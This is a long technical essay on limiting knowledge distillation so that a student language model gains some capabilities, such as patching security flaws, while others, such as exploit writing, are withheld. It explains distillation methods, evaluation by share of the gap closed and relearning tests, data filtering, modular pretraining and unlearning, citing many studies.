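# Can distillation pass on some capabilities and withhold others?

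## What distillation is and what it would mean to limit it

Distillation is training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger, and the aim is usually to get most of its ability into a model that costs less to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, who had compressed a large collection of models into a single small one. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that frontier laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

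Most of that work tries to copy as much as possible. Limiting a distillation means trying to give the student some of the teacher's abilities and not others. A company might want a small model that helps a hospital's security staff read logs, find misconfigured servers and patch them, but doesn't write working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. The obvious way to try this is through the choice of prompts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats the selection and volume of prompts as a way to target specific skills. That leaves open whether the student also gains skills outside the target.

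### Models, tokens and training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

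Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions until it is trained further. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) call a teacher and student same-origin when both come from the same base model, and cross-origin otherwise.

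Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. At each position in an example, the update makes the actual next token more probable.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of on examples. The model tries a problem, a grader scores the result, and the update makes successful attempts more likely. The score gives the model little information. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a student model that wrongly answers "21" to an arithmetic question. The student learns to avoid that attempt, but the grade doesn't show whether the mistake was in the order of operations or in the sums.

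LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed for either kind of training. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, which consists of two thin tables for each large table of weights. The model adds the product of the thin tables to the large one. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and an add-on of rank 32, meaning that the thin tables are 32 numbers wide, training adjusts 262,144 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. A developer can restore the original model by removing the add-on.

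### Three forms of distillation

In logit distillation the student learns to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token. The standard measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, write for two distributions P and Q as

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) × log [ P(token) / Q(token) ]

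with the sum running over all tokens. Suppose that the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and that the vocabulary holds only three tokens. The table uses logarithms to base 2, so the results are in bits. Forward KL puts the teacher in the place of P, and reverse KL puts the student there.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Forward KL term | Reverse KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.340 | −0.243 |
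| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.200 | −0.100 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.200 | +0.800 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.340 | 0.457 |

Both sums would be zero if the student matched the teacher exactly. They differ because each weights the disagreements by a different model's probabilities. Forward KL penalises the student most for assigning low probability to tokens that the teacher assigns high probability. Nearly all of the reverse KL comes from "Melbourne", which has a high probability under the student and a low one under the teacher.

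Logit distillation usually minimises the forward KL, averaged over every position in the training text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, show that the usual training loss equals the teacher's entropy, meaning its uncertainty about the next token, plus the forward KL. In the example, the loss is 1.157 + 0.340 = 1.497 bits. The student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the forward KL.

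This gives the student a full ranking of the alternatives at each position, including the wrong ones. Hinton and colleagues thought that much of a teacher's knowledge is in that ranking. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot, and the ratio is some evidence of how the teacher generalises. The developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, and in the standard form the two models must share a vocabulary.

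Sequence distillation needs only the teacher's text. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced it for machine translation. Kim and Rush trained a teacher, had it translate the training sentences, and trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. With today's models, this amounts to fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. At each position the student sees only the token the teacher wrote. The student's loss is log(1/0.50), or 1 bit, if that token is "Canberra", and log(1/0.10), or 3.32 bits, if it is "Sydney". The average of the three possible losses, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, is 1.497 bits, the same as the loss in logit distillation. Over many samples, then, both forms train the student in the same direction, but logit distillation does so with less noise. A single answer is also a small sample of what the teacher could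 write. In Kim and Rush's German–English experiments, the one translation kept for each sentence had on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability.

In both forms, developers usually train the student on text it did not write. In use, the student continues from its own words, and an early mistake can lead it into text unlike any it was trained on. Song and Zheng cite a classic worst-case result from imitation learning that if the learner errs at a small rate ε on the expert's path, its total error over T steps can grow with εT², so doubling the length can quadruple the total error.

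On-policy distillation removes this mismatch by having the student write the text while the teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines' version works as follows.

1. The student answers a prompt, and the software records the probability it gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher reads the same answer and computes its own probability for each of those tokens.
3. The difference between the two log-probabilities becomes the score.
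4. An update borrowed from reinforcement learning makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

In the three-token example, the student scores log(0.10/0.40), or −2, for writing "Melbourne" and +0.485 for writing "Canberra". The average score over what the student would write is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so raising the average lowers the divergence.

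In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each of the student's tokens given the tokens before it. Thinking Machines gives an example in which a small student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The tokens that begin the misleading phrases receive the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer receives none, because it follows predictably from the preceding tokens. The company compares sequence distillation to watching a chess grandmaster play, reinforcement learning to playing without a coach, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of one's own moves.

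Song and Zheng point out that when the teacher scores only the tokens the student chooses, a low score does not identify a better token. When the update pushes "Melbourne" down, the logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. If the student gives "Canberra" five times the probability of "Sydney", then the logit for "Canberra" rises five times as much, whatever the teacher prefers. The logit of a token to which the student gives almost no probability barely rises. Scoring every token in the vocabulary fixes this but takes more computation.

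Developers mix these forms. Who writes the training text and the direction of the divergence are separate choices, and Agarwal and colleagues vary both, with a setting that fixes the fraction of the text that comes from the student. The phrase "selective distillation" also has an established meaning that can cause confusion. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* (Tavor, Ebenspanger and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean applying the teacher's signal to only some positions, tokens or examples in order to save computation, not to withhold an ability.

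The forms of distillation differ in what a developer who wants to withhold an ability can inspect before training. Sequence distillation produces a fixed body of text that the developer can read and filter. Logit distillation adds, at every position, probabilities for tokens that never appear in the text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text during training, so the developer can review only the prompts in advance.

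### Facts, skills and traits

A student model may acquire facts, skills and behavioural traits. A fact is something it can state, such as which versions of a program contain a certain flaw. A skill is something it can do on cases it has not seen, such as finding that type of flaw in new code. A behavioural trait is a tendency in how it acts, such as its tone, its preferences, how long it reasons or how readily it refuses.

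Training can affect these differently. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and followed instructions well. It tested knowledge and behaviour separately because training on the documents could damage the behaviour. LMSYS (2026), a research group that builds software for running and training models, distilled one trait, a teacher's habit of shorter reasoning, into a student while the student's performance held steady. Song and Zheng, citing earlier work on imitation, warn that a student can closely copy a teacher's answer style and still lack the competence behind it. A fluent, confident security report from a student is therefore weak evidence that it can do security work. People normally use "capabilities" to mean facts and skills, and we can infer little about either from whether a trait has transferred.

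A model shows a capability when it succeeds at the relevant task in ordinary use. A capability is latent when the model does not show it but a little further training brings it out. For example, a model that refuses every request for an exploit may still have the latent capability to write one.

A small experiment by Hinton and colleagues shows how a test score can understate what a student has acquired. They distilled a classifier of handwritten digits and left every picture of a 3 out of the student's training set. The teacher had learned all ten digits, and its probabilities for the other pictures still included a value for "3". The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mostly because a single number, its built-in bias towards answering "3", was much too low. After the researchers raised it, the errors on threes fell to 14. So the student already recognised most threes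 before the change, and it had also learned nearly all it needed to recognise the rest. However, a digit classifier is very different from a language model, and shifting a bias is a smaller change than even a little training.

### Scope and the share of the gap closed

To limit a distillation, a developer first writes a scope, stating which capabilities the distillation should pass on and which it should withhold. To make the scope testable, the developer picks a kept set of tasks to represent the capabilities to pass on and a withheld set to represent those to withhold. In the hospital example, the kept set might include log analysis and patching, and the withheld set might include exploit writing.

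Raw scores on these sets are hard to compare, because one may be harder than the other and the teacher may be stronger on one. A ratio helps:

share of the gap closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

If the student scores 20 on the kept set before distillation and 36 after, and the teacher scores 60, the student has gained 16 of the 40 points that separated them, a share of 0.4. If the same student goes from 10 to 12 on the withheld set, where the teacher scores 50, the share is 2/40, or 0.05. A well-limited distillation has a high share on the kept set and a share near zero on the withheld set.

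The ratio adapts a measure that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 for the opposite arrangement, in which a weak model supervises a strong one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes this measure, "performance gap recovered", as the strong model's gain over its weak supervisor divided by the gain it would make if trained on correct answers. A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means no improvement on the weak model. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) specifies that the measure breaks down when the weak model beats the strong model trained on correct answers. The distillation ratio is likewise meaningless on any test where the student already beats the teacher.

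The share is also unreliable when the gap is small. With a teacher at 22 and a student at 20, one point of luck changes the share by 0.5. Even with the larger gap in the example above, a score of 36 on a test of 100 questions has a standard error of nearly 5 points, or 0.12 of the gap, and the other two scores add more uncertainty.

The share measures only what distillation added, so it leaves out what the student could already do. If a student scores 55 on exploit tasks both before and after distillation, and its teacher scores 60, the share is zero, but the student can still write exploits. Anyone evaluating a withheld capability therefore needs the student's absolute score as well as the share.

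### Two standards of success

The weaker standard is that the student does not show the withheld capability. The student's score on the withheld set should stay low even when testers prompt it competently and try hard to elicit the behaviour.

The stronger standard requires that nobody can quickly train the student to gain the withheld capability. A relearning test checks this by briefly training the finished student on examples from the withheld domain and measuring how fast its score on the withheld set climbs. Almost any model can learn almost anything with enough training, so the student's speed has to be compared with that of a filtered-data baseline, a model trained from scratch without data on the withheld domain and then put through the same brief training. If the student needs 200 examples to reach a score that the baseline reaches after 20,000, the capability was latent in the student.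 If they need about the same number, the student had little head start. The test measures how many examples or how much computing time relearning takes, but someone still has to decide how much is enough to meet the standard.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues make a related objection in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They argue that researchers who test a defence against copying only right after distillation are assuming that nobody will train the student further.

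Which standard applies depends on who distills the model and how they release the student. A developer shrinking its own model has the most control, since it has the teacher's probabilities, the prompts and the student. If it serves the student only through its own systems and doesn't let customers fine-tune it, the weaker standard may be enough. If it publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, and only the stronger standard gives much assurance. CNAS mentions Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller models with open weights.

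A licensor lets others train on its model's outputs. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside a company or under a permissive licence. It contrasts this with covert copying, which typically breaks the owner's terms and can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures. A licensor can choose which prompts to answer and whether to return probabilities along with the text, but it usually can't control what the student model learned earlier or what the customer will teach it later.

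An evaluator, such as an outside auditor or a customer's safety team, may receive only the finished student. Without a copy of the student from before distillation, the evaluator cannot compute the share of the gap closed and has to rely on absolute scores and relearning speed.

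## Deciding what to withhold, and whether it can be separated

A request such as "help with security, but no exploits" is too vague to test. Someone has to break it into tasks, decide which ones the student should learn, and set in advance the score that will count as success. Most of the argument will be about tasks that defenders need but that are also useful to attackers.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models without text on biological threats. They write that drawing such boundaries usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit, and they avoided this problem by using an existing multiple-choice test, WMDP-Bio, to define the withheld domain. Their kept set included school and college biology but left out virology and medical genomics, which overlapped too much with WMDP-Bio. Researchers can drop overlapping topics from both sets, but a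 hospital can't, because its staff will ask about them.

### Writing the scope

A scope should name tasks rather than intentions, because a penetration tester and a burglar may type the same request. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that limits on capability should hold in every context, because people get past context-dependent rules by presenting harmful requests as educational. They also distinguish filtering from curation. Filtering removes unwanted data from everything available, while curation starts with a list of wanted capabilities and gathers data only for those. Distillation is well suited to curation because the developer chooses the prompts. But no list covers every capability, so a scope needs a rule for tasks that nobody thought of. The simplest rule is to treat them as disputed until someone decides.

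The table below shows an example scope for the hospital. Its thresholds are illustrative and assume the scores from the earlier example, in which the student starts at 20 on the kept set and 10 on the withheld set, and the teacher scores 60 and 50.

| Task | Place in the scope | Threshold after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Find signs of a break-in in server logs | Kept | Share of the gap closed at least 0.6 |
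| Patch a known flaw | Kept | Share at least 0.6 |
| Ordinary programming | Kept, as a neighbour | At most 2 points below the student's earlier score |
| Rank flaws by how urgently they need a patch | Disputed, ruled kept | Share at least 0.4; an answer with attack code counts as wrong |
| Explain in outline how a published attack worked | Disputed, ruled kept | Share at least 0.4; an answer with attack code counts as wrong |
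| Write an input that crashes a program, to confirm a flaw | Disputed, ruled withheld | Share at most 0.1 |
| Write a working exploit | Withheld | Score at most 14; if outsiders can fine-tune the student, relearning takes at least half as many examples as the filtered-data baseline needs |

The limit of 14 lets the student close up to a tenth of the 40-point gap on exploit writing. On a test of 100 tasks, a score of 12 has a standard error of about 3 points, so a student that scores 12 may have a true score above the limit. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about 1 point. Whoever is responsible for the hospital's security should decide the disputed rows before training starts, because afterwards people will be tempted to move whichever row the student failed.

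An average over the withheld set can also hide uneven results. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They defined nested groups of proteins to withhold, from all viral proteins and their close relatives, to those of viruses that infect humans, to those of influenza A alone. In the largest model, leaving all viral proteins out of training lowered the accuracy of predictions about viral mutations by 0.124, on a rank-correlation scale where 1 is a perfect ordering. Most of that drop came from retroviruses, where accuracy fell by 0.342, while for the family that includes influenza it fell by only 0.018. Someone who mainly wanted to withhold capability on influenza could have mistaken the average for success, so each withheld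 task that matters needs its own threshold.

### Why some skills need others

Patching a flaw and exploiting it both start with reading the code, noticing the mistake and working out which inputs reach it. Distillation that passes on patching therefore also passes on many of the steps of exploit writing, and withholding the ability to find flaws would ruin the patching.

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses an artificial task to study this kind of dependence. The network receives a string of ones and zeros and has to work out the parity of the bits at certain positions, meaning whether the number of ones there is odd or even. Four of the bits act as switches, and each switch has its own 4 positions among 64 other bits. The network isn't told which positions matter. When one switch is on, the answer is the parity of its 4 bits, and when all four are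 on, it is the parity of all 16.

They trained 40 networks on equal parts of the four simple tasks and the composite one, and 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, typically within 200 million. They trained another 40 on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples, even though all their examples were of that task, compared with one in five for the first group.

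Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network's first layer learns the four small parities and its second layer combines them. This would make the task easier, because the network would only have to learn how 4 values combine instead of 16, and a parity gets exponentially harder to learn as the number of bits grows. Consistent with this, only 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer instead of two learned the composite task, and those 19 learned it much more slowly.

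The experiment shows that withholding simple skills can prevent a network from learning a composite skill that the planner wants to keep, but it doesn't show that a network with the simple skills must also have the composite one. The networks learned the simple tasks first, and for a while they couldn't do the composite task. But at that stage they needed far less further training to learn it than a network without the simple skills. If exploit writing is mostly a combination of skills that patching also uses, a student could meet the weaker standard by not writing exploits and still fail a relearning test.

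How far this carries over to real models is uncertain. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad body of text. Distillation also differs from their set-up, because the student has usually picked up many simple skills in pre-training, and a teacher's worked answer gives it much more to learn from than the label "odd" or "even".

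### When unrelated skills share neurons

Two skills can be hard to separate even if neither needs the other. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity tasks that used different switches and positions. They then pruned each network by deleting neurons, starting with those that mattered least to the first family's composite task. They deleted as many as they could while still being able to restore that task with 1,000 steps of further training. Often a little training also restored some of the network's ability on the other family's composite task.

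The two capabilities were entangled, meaning that they relied on some of the same parts of the network, so it was difficult to remove one without the other. The extent of the entanglement depended heavily on the network's random starting weights, and in some networks pruning did remove the unwanted task. Michaud and colleagues got better results by first training the network further on the wanted task with a penalty on the size of each neuron's weights. The penalty pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero unless the neuron contributes enough to the wanted task. After this training, they could not recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

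Michaud and colleagues also compared pruning with distillation as ways to make a small, narrow model. When the task was to recognise handwritten even digits, pruned networks reached 97% accuracy with fewer neurons and less data than distilled ones. For language models, the task was to predict Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta with about a billion weights, then trained it a little more on Python, and they distilled the larger Llama-3.1-8B into new networks. The pruned models did better for a given size and amount of data, though they call this finding tentative. The comparison gave pruning an advantage, because the pruned model had already been through Meta's pre-training while the distilled students started from nothing. We can therefore infer little from it about distilling into a pre-trained student, which is the usual case.

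A side result is more directly relevant to separability. Deleting neurons at random worked about as well, after further training, as deleting the ones that seemed least involved in Python. If the model had a distinct set of Python neurons and the method could find them, random deletion should have done more harm than targeted deletion.

Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, so nobody knows what else those models could still do. They also used a simple pruning method, and a better one might separate skills more cleanly. They leave open whether a general model is a large collection of task-specific circuits or something closer to a single algorithm. In the first case, a developer could in principle move only the wanted circuits into a small model. In the second, a narrow model as strong as a general one might be hard to make.

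### Leaving knowledge out from the start

Studies of factual domains are more encouraging than the parity tasks, which involve no facts. Researchers in these studies train baseline models on filtered data. A distilled student rarely starts without knowledge of the domain, because its pre-training has usually covered it. The results therefore show separation under good conditions.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter, which used a list of suspicious terms, removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9% from the final stage. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of WMDP-Bio that scores each answer separately, so that the model can't compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated capabilities, and they report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000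 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the withheld subject.

That is much more resistance than earlier safeguards offered, but it isn't expensive to overcome. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to obtain than the computing, and note that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

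Filtering whole documents is crude, since an article about hydroponic farming may contain one sentence about disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens, either by excluding them from the training signal or by replacing them with a blank. They withheld medicine and tried to keep biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained with blanks predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Compared with unfiltered models, they did slightly worse on biology questions and not noticeably worse on other subjects.

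Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured the damage to biology more closely, in models with 113 million to about 1 billion weights. They compared both kinds of filtering with their own method, which adds suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table gives their results for the largest models. The first three columns of numbers show how much the loss on correct answers rose compared with an unfiltered model, so a higher number means less ability. The last column shows how much medical text the model needed in fine-tuning to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

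| Method | Medicine (withheld) | Biology (nearest kept) | General subjects | Tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

Loss barely rose on general subjects, but it did rise on biology. Under both kinds of filtering, the rise on biology was about a third of the rise on medicine. Under suppression, it was a seventh. Rathi and Radford compared the two filters at matched levels of medical loss and found that token filtering raised loss on biology less, but didn't eliminate the rise.

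Glarou and Jaggi's relearning figures look alarming next to those of O'Brien and colleagues, since a hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel. Part of the difference probably comes from how each group measured relearning, although the models also differ in size. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one, and a model may partly reach that level by picking up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues used questions about specialised facts. A relearning threshold should therefore be based on the tasks in the scope, not on how well the student predicts text on the subject.

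All filters depend on labels, which contain mistakes. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to confine a subject to weights that they could later remove. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled biology could change only the reserved weights. For a sample of the other articles, the team switched off the reserved weights so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

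The resulting model was worse at biology than two filtered models, one trained without biology articles and the other without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, its loss was between theirs. The method needed 5 to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. The model took 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same as the more strictly filtered model, while a model that had undergone unlearning after training took 13 million.

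In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several domains at once. They gave each model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They call the set of capabilities that a given version should have its "capability profile". With four removable modules, one training run can yield 16 profiles. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching modules off gave results close to those of data filtering.

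Separation worked better in larger models. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general language structure, which text on any subject can teach, while larger ones learn more about specific domains. But their cybersecurity module would not solve the hospital's problem. It covers research papers on both attack and defence, and they measured success by how well the model predicts such papers. They warn that clean separation may be impossible by any method when wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap substantially.

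### Whether facts separate better than skills

There is some direct evidence that facts are easier to withhold than skills. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports how much of each ability language models retained after their weights were altered. They retained only 3 to 16% of their performance on memorised text and 74 to 86% on factual questions that they had to answer from memory. They retained 93 to 99% on questions where the source was in the prompt, and 95 to 106% on logical reasoning. Recall and reasoning thus seem to rely on partly different mechanisms. Arithmetic is an exception, because most people would call it a skill, yet the models retained only 66 to 74% of their performance on arithmetic-heavy mathematics, less than on factual recall.

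O'Brien and colleagues similarly found that filtering removed facts about biological threats but not the ability to read and apply them. Their filtered models did well on questions about these threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering therefore offers little protection if users can find the facts through a web search.

The filtering studies are a weak test of whether skills can be withheld, because they chose domains that depend heavily on facts. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) selected medical training questions by difficulty, and the model's medical performance fell. The same kind of selection can be harmless or even helpful in mathematics, and the paper infers that correct facts matter more in medicine than in mathematics. Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, also withheld medicine, and WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge. Lisp is the closest to a skill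 among the withheld domains, but the loss on Lisp code could rise just because the model doesn't know the syntax.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for text about medicine, which is only a proxy for the text that makes a model good at medicine. This kind of proxy may be worse for skills. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) compared giving models facts, such as definitions and formulas, with giving them procedures, such as ways to break a problem down and check a solution. Procedures helped more across tasks. Advice such as "test each assumption in turn" could come from a security manual or a mathematics textbook, and a filter that looks for security terms would let it through. The experiment suggests that a filter aimed at facts could miss the more useful material, though it doesn't establish that a procedure learned in one field works in another.

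The protein models offer a better test, because predicting the effect of a mutation takes more than recalling a fact. As Maiwald and colleagues scaled their models from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the score of the model trained without viral proteins rose by 0.071. So roughly a third of the improvement came from other proteins, though the estimate is loose (13 to 60%). Filtering harmed predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of protein stability, perhaps because stability depends on physics that all proteins share. The two models improved almost equally on non-viral proteins, so the filter withheld part of the viral skill with little effect on the non-viral one. However, fine-tuning restored the missing part for less than $80.

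I would sort capabilities more by whether the student could learn them from the remaining training material than by whether they are facts or skills.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge because it comes from a small share of documents. Exploit writing depends partly on such knowledge, since the details of a particular flaw may appear in only a few places, but it also depends on the habit of reading code for mistakes, which appears wherever programmers discuss their work. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a model may also re-derive withheld information from harmless data.

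### Questions for the planner

1. Does any kept task contain a withheld task as a step? Someone who does the job should write out the steps. If the hospital's staff have to crash a program to be sure that a patch works, then the scope above has crash inputs in the wrong place.

2. Does the kept set already contain every step of the withheld task? If so, the developer should not publish the weights without a relearning test.

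3. Can the student do the withheld task before distillation if the relevant facts are in the prompt? If it can, it lacks only the facts, and anyone able to look them up can supply them. If it can't, the teacher's worked answers might teach the missing skill.

4. Do two reviewers agree on which of the teacher's answers belong to the withheld domain? They can label a few hundred independently. Frequent disagreement means that a filter will miss a lot, and misses are costly. When Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled, the filtered models did as well on the withheld domains as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training.

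5. How quickly does the nearest kept task suffer as the filter widens? A developer can train a few small students with filters of different widths and plot the kept score against the withheld one. If the two fall together, the tasks probably depend on the same material, and the developer will have to give up some of the kept task or control access to the withheld one by other means.

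## Preparing the teacher: removing a capability before distilling

Most developers who want to withhold a capability from a student already have a teacher with that capability, and training a new teacher on filtered data would be expensive. A cheaper option is to train the existing teacher to perform badly in the withheld domain and then distil it. Because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, it may not acquire a skill that the teacher still has but no longer shows.

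The first step is unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a capability from a finished model. On its own, it has a poor record. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned an unlearned model on medical text, its loss on such text fell steeply almost at once. Their filtered models were up to ten times more resistant to relearning, and the gap grew with model size. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that several well-known unlearning methods all failed to prevent relearning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates (update sizes). In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether distilling an unlearned model would make the removal last.

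### Three ways to make a teacher incompetent

Lee and colleagues built two test cases. In one, they trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal parts English and Korean, and tried to keep the English and withhold the Korean. In the other, they trained a model with 300 million weights on arithmetic and English text, and tried to keep addition and subtraction while withholding multiplication and division. For each case they also trained a baseline model on filtered data.

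They compared three unlearning methods. GradDiff, short for gradient difference, trains on a loss of the form

a × L(kept) − b × L(withheld)

where L is the ordinary next-token loss and a and b set the balance. Lowering this makes the model better on kept text and worse on withheld text. Suppose that "The capital of Australia is" belongs to the withheld domain and the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.70. GradDiff pushes that probability towards zero. The loss on that token then grows without limit, so the training has no natural end.

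MaxEnt, short for maximum entropy, also protects performance on kept text, but on withheld text it rewards the model for being uncertain. If the vocabulary contained only Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, the goal would be to give each a probability of one third. This objective does have an end point, because no distribution is more uncertain than an even one.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on the numbers inside the network. At each layer, the model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h. RMU minimises

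‖h(withheld) − c·u‖² + a × ‖h(kept) − h_original(kept)‖²

where u is a fixed random direction and c sets its length. On withheld text, the later layers receive something close to noise and make poor predictions from it. On kept text, the second term holds the numbers near their original values.

The table shows the losses in the language case at the lowest and highest of the eight learning rates that Lee and colleagues tried for each method. Before unlearning, the loss was 4.94 on English and 3.47 on Korean. These losses use natural logarithms.

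| Method | English, lowest rate | Korean, lowest rate | English, highest rate | Korean, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 5.03 | 30.56 | 5.08 | 35.13 |
| MaxEnt | 4.94 | 11.33 | 4.99 | 12.38 |
| RMU | 5.46 | 7.27 | 9.85 | 11.28 |

A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in this vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.5, so MaxEnt almost exactly reached its target. GradDiff raised the loss far above that, producing a model that gives the correct Korean tokens far less probability than a uniform guess would. RMU couldn't harm Korean much without also harming English.

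Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, object to this kind of overshoot. Unlearning should produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data, which would make it ignorant rather than confidently wrong. They tested six methods, including GradDiff and RMU, on a model with a billion weights that had learned facts about invented authors. Five of the six reached or passed the right level of forgetting at some learning rate, but none had a built-in way to stop there. Overshooting can also reveal what the developer removed, because that text becomes less familiar to the model than text it has never seen.

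Small changes in the settings can also have large effects. In the arithmetic case, raising GradDiff's learning rate from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 83% to 1.5%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction from 91% to 82%. A developer has to try many settings and measure accuracy on both the kept and the withheld capabilities at each one.

### Copying a model that never learned

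Lee and colleagues also tested an ideal teacher, the filtered-data baseline, which has no withheld capability to pass on. They distilled it into two students, one that had already learned both domains and one that started from random weights. Both students trained by logit distillation on text from both domains, so on Korean text the student that already knew Korean had to copy the predictions of a model that had never learned it.

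By the end, the student that started out capable behaved almost exactly like its teacher. The researchers then tested relearning by fine-tuning for 500 steps on about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates and took the best result at every checkpoint, as a determined attacker would. The initially capable student relearned much faster than either the fresh student or the baseline.

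The likely explanation is that many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs. Distillation corrects the student only where its probabilities differ from the teacher's, so training never required the network to remove the parts that process Korean. A small change that stops the network from using those parts would have been enough. Fine-tuning on Korean can quickly reverse a small change, but the fresh student has no such parts to reconnect.

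The teacher here was as free of the capability as a teacher can be, yet the capability remained latent in the student. This suggests that removing a capability from the teacher is not enough to remove it from a student that already has it.

### Distilling into a fresh student

The researchers then distilled each unlearned teacher into a new student with random weights, using the original training text and as many training steps as the original model had taken. With all three methods and in both test cases, the student resisted relearning better than its teacher did, and sometimes nearly as well as the filtered-data baseline. The test was hard enough that even the baseline reached about 50% accuracy on the withheld arithmetic operations.

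Only the unlearning step needs labelled examples. In the language case these made up less than 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a label for every document.

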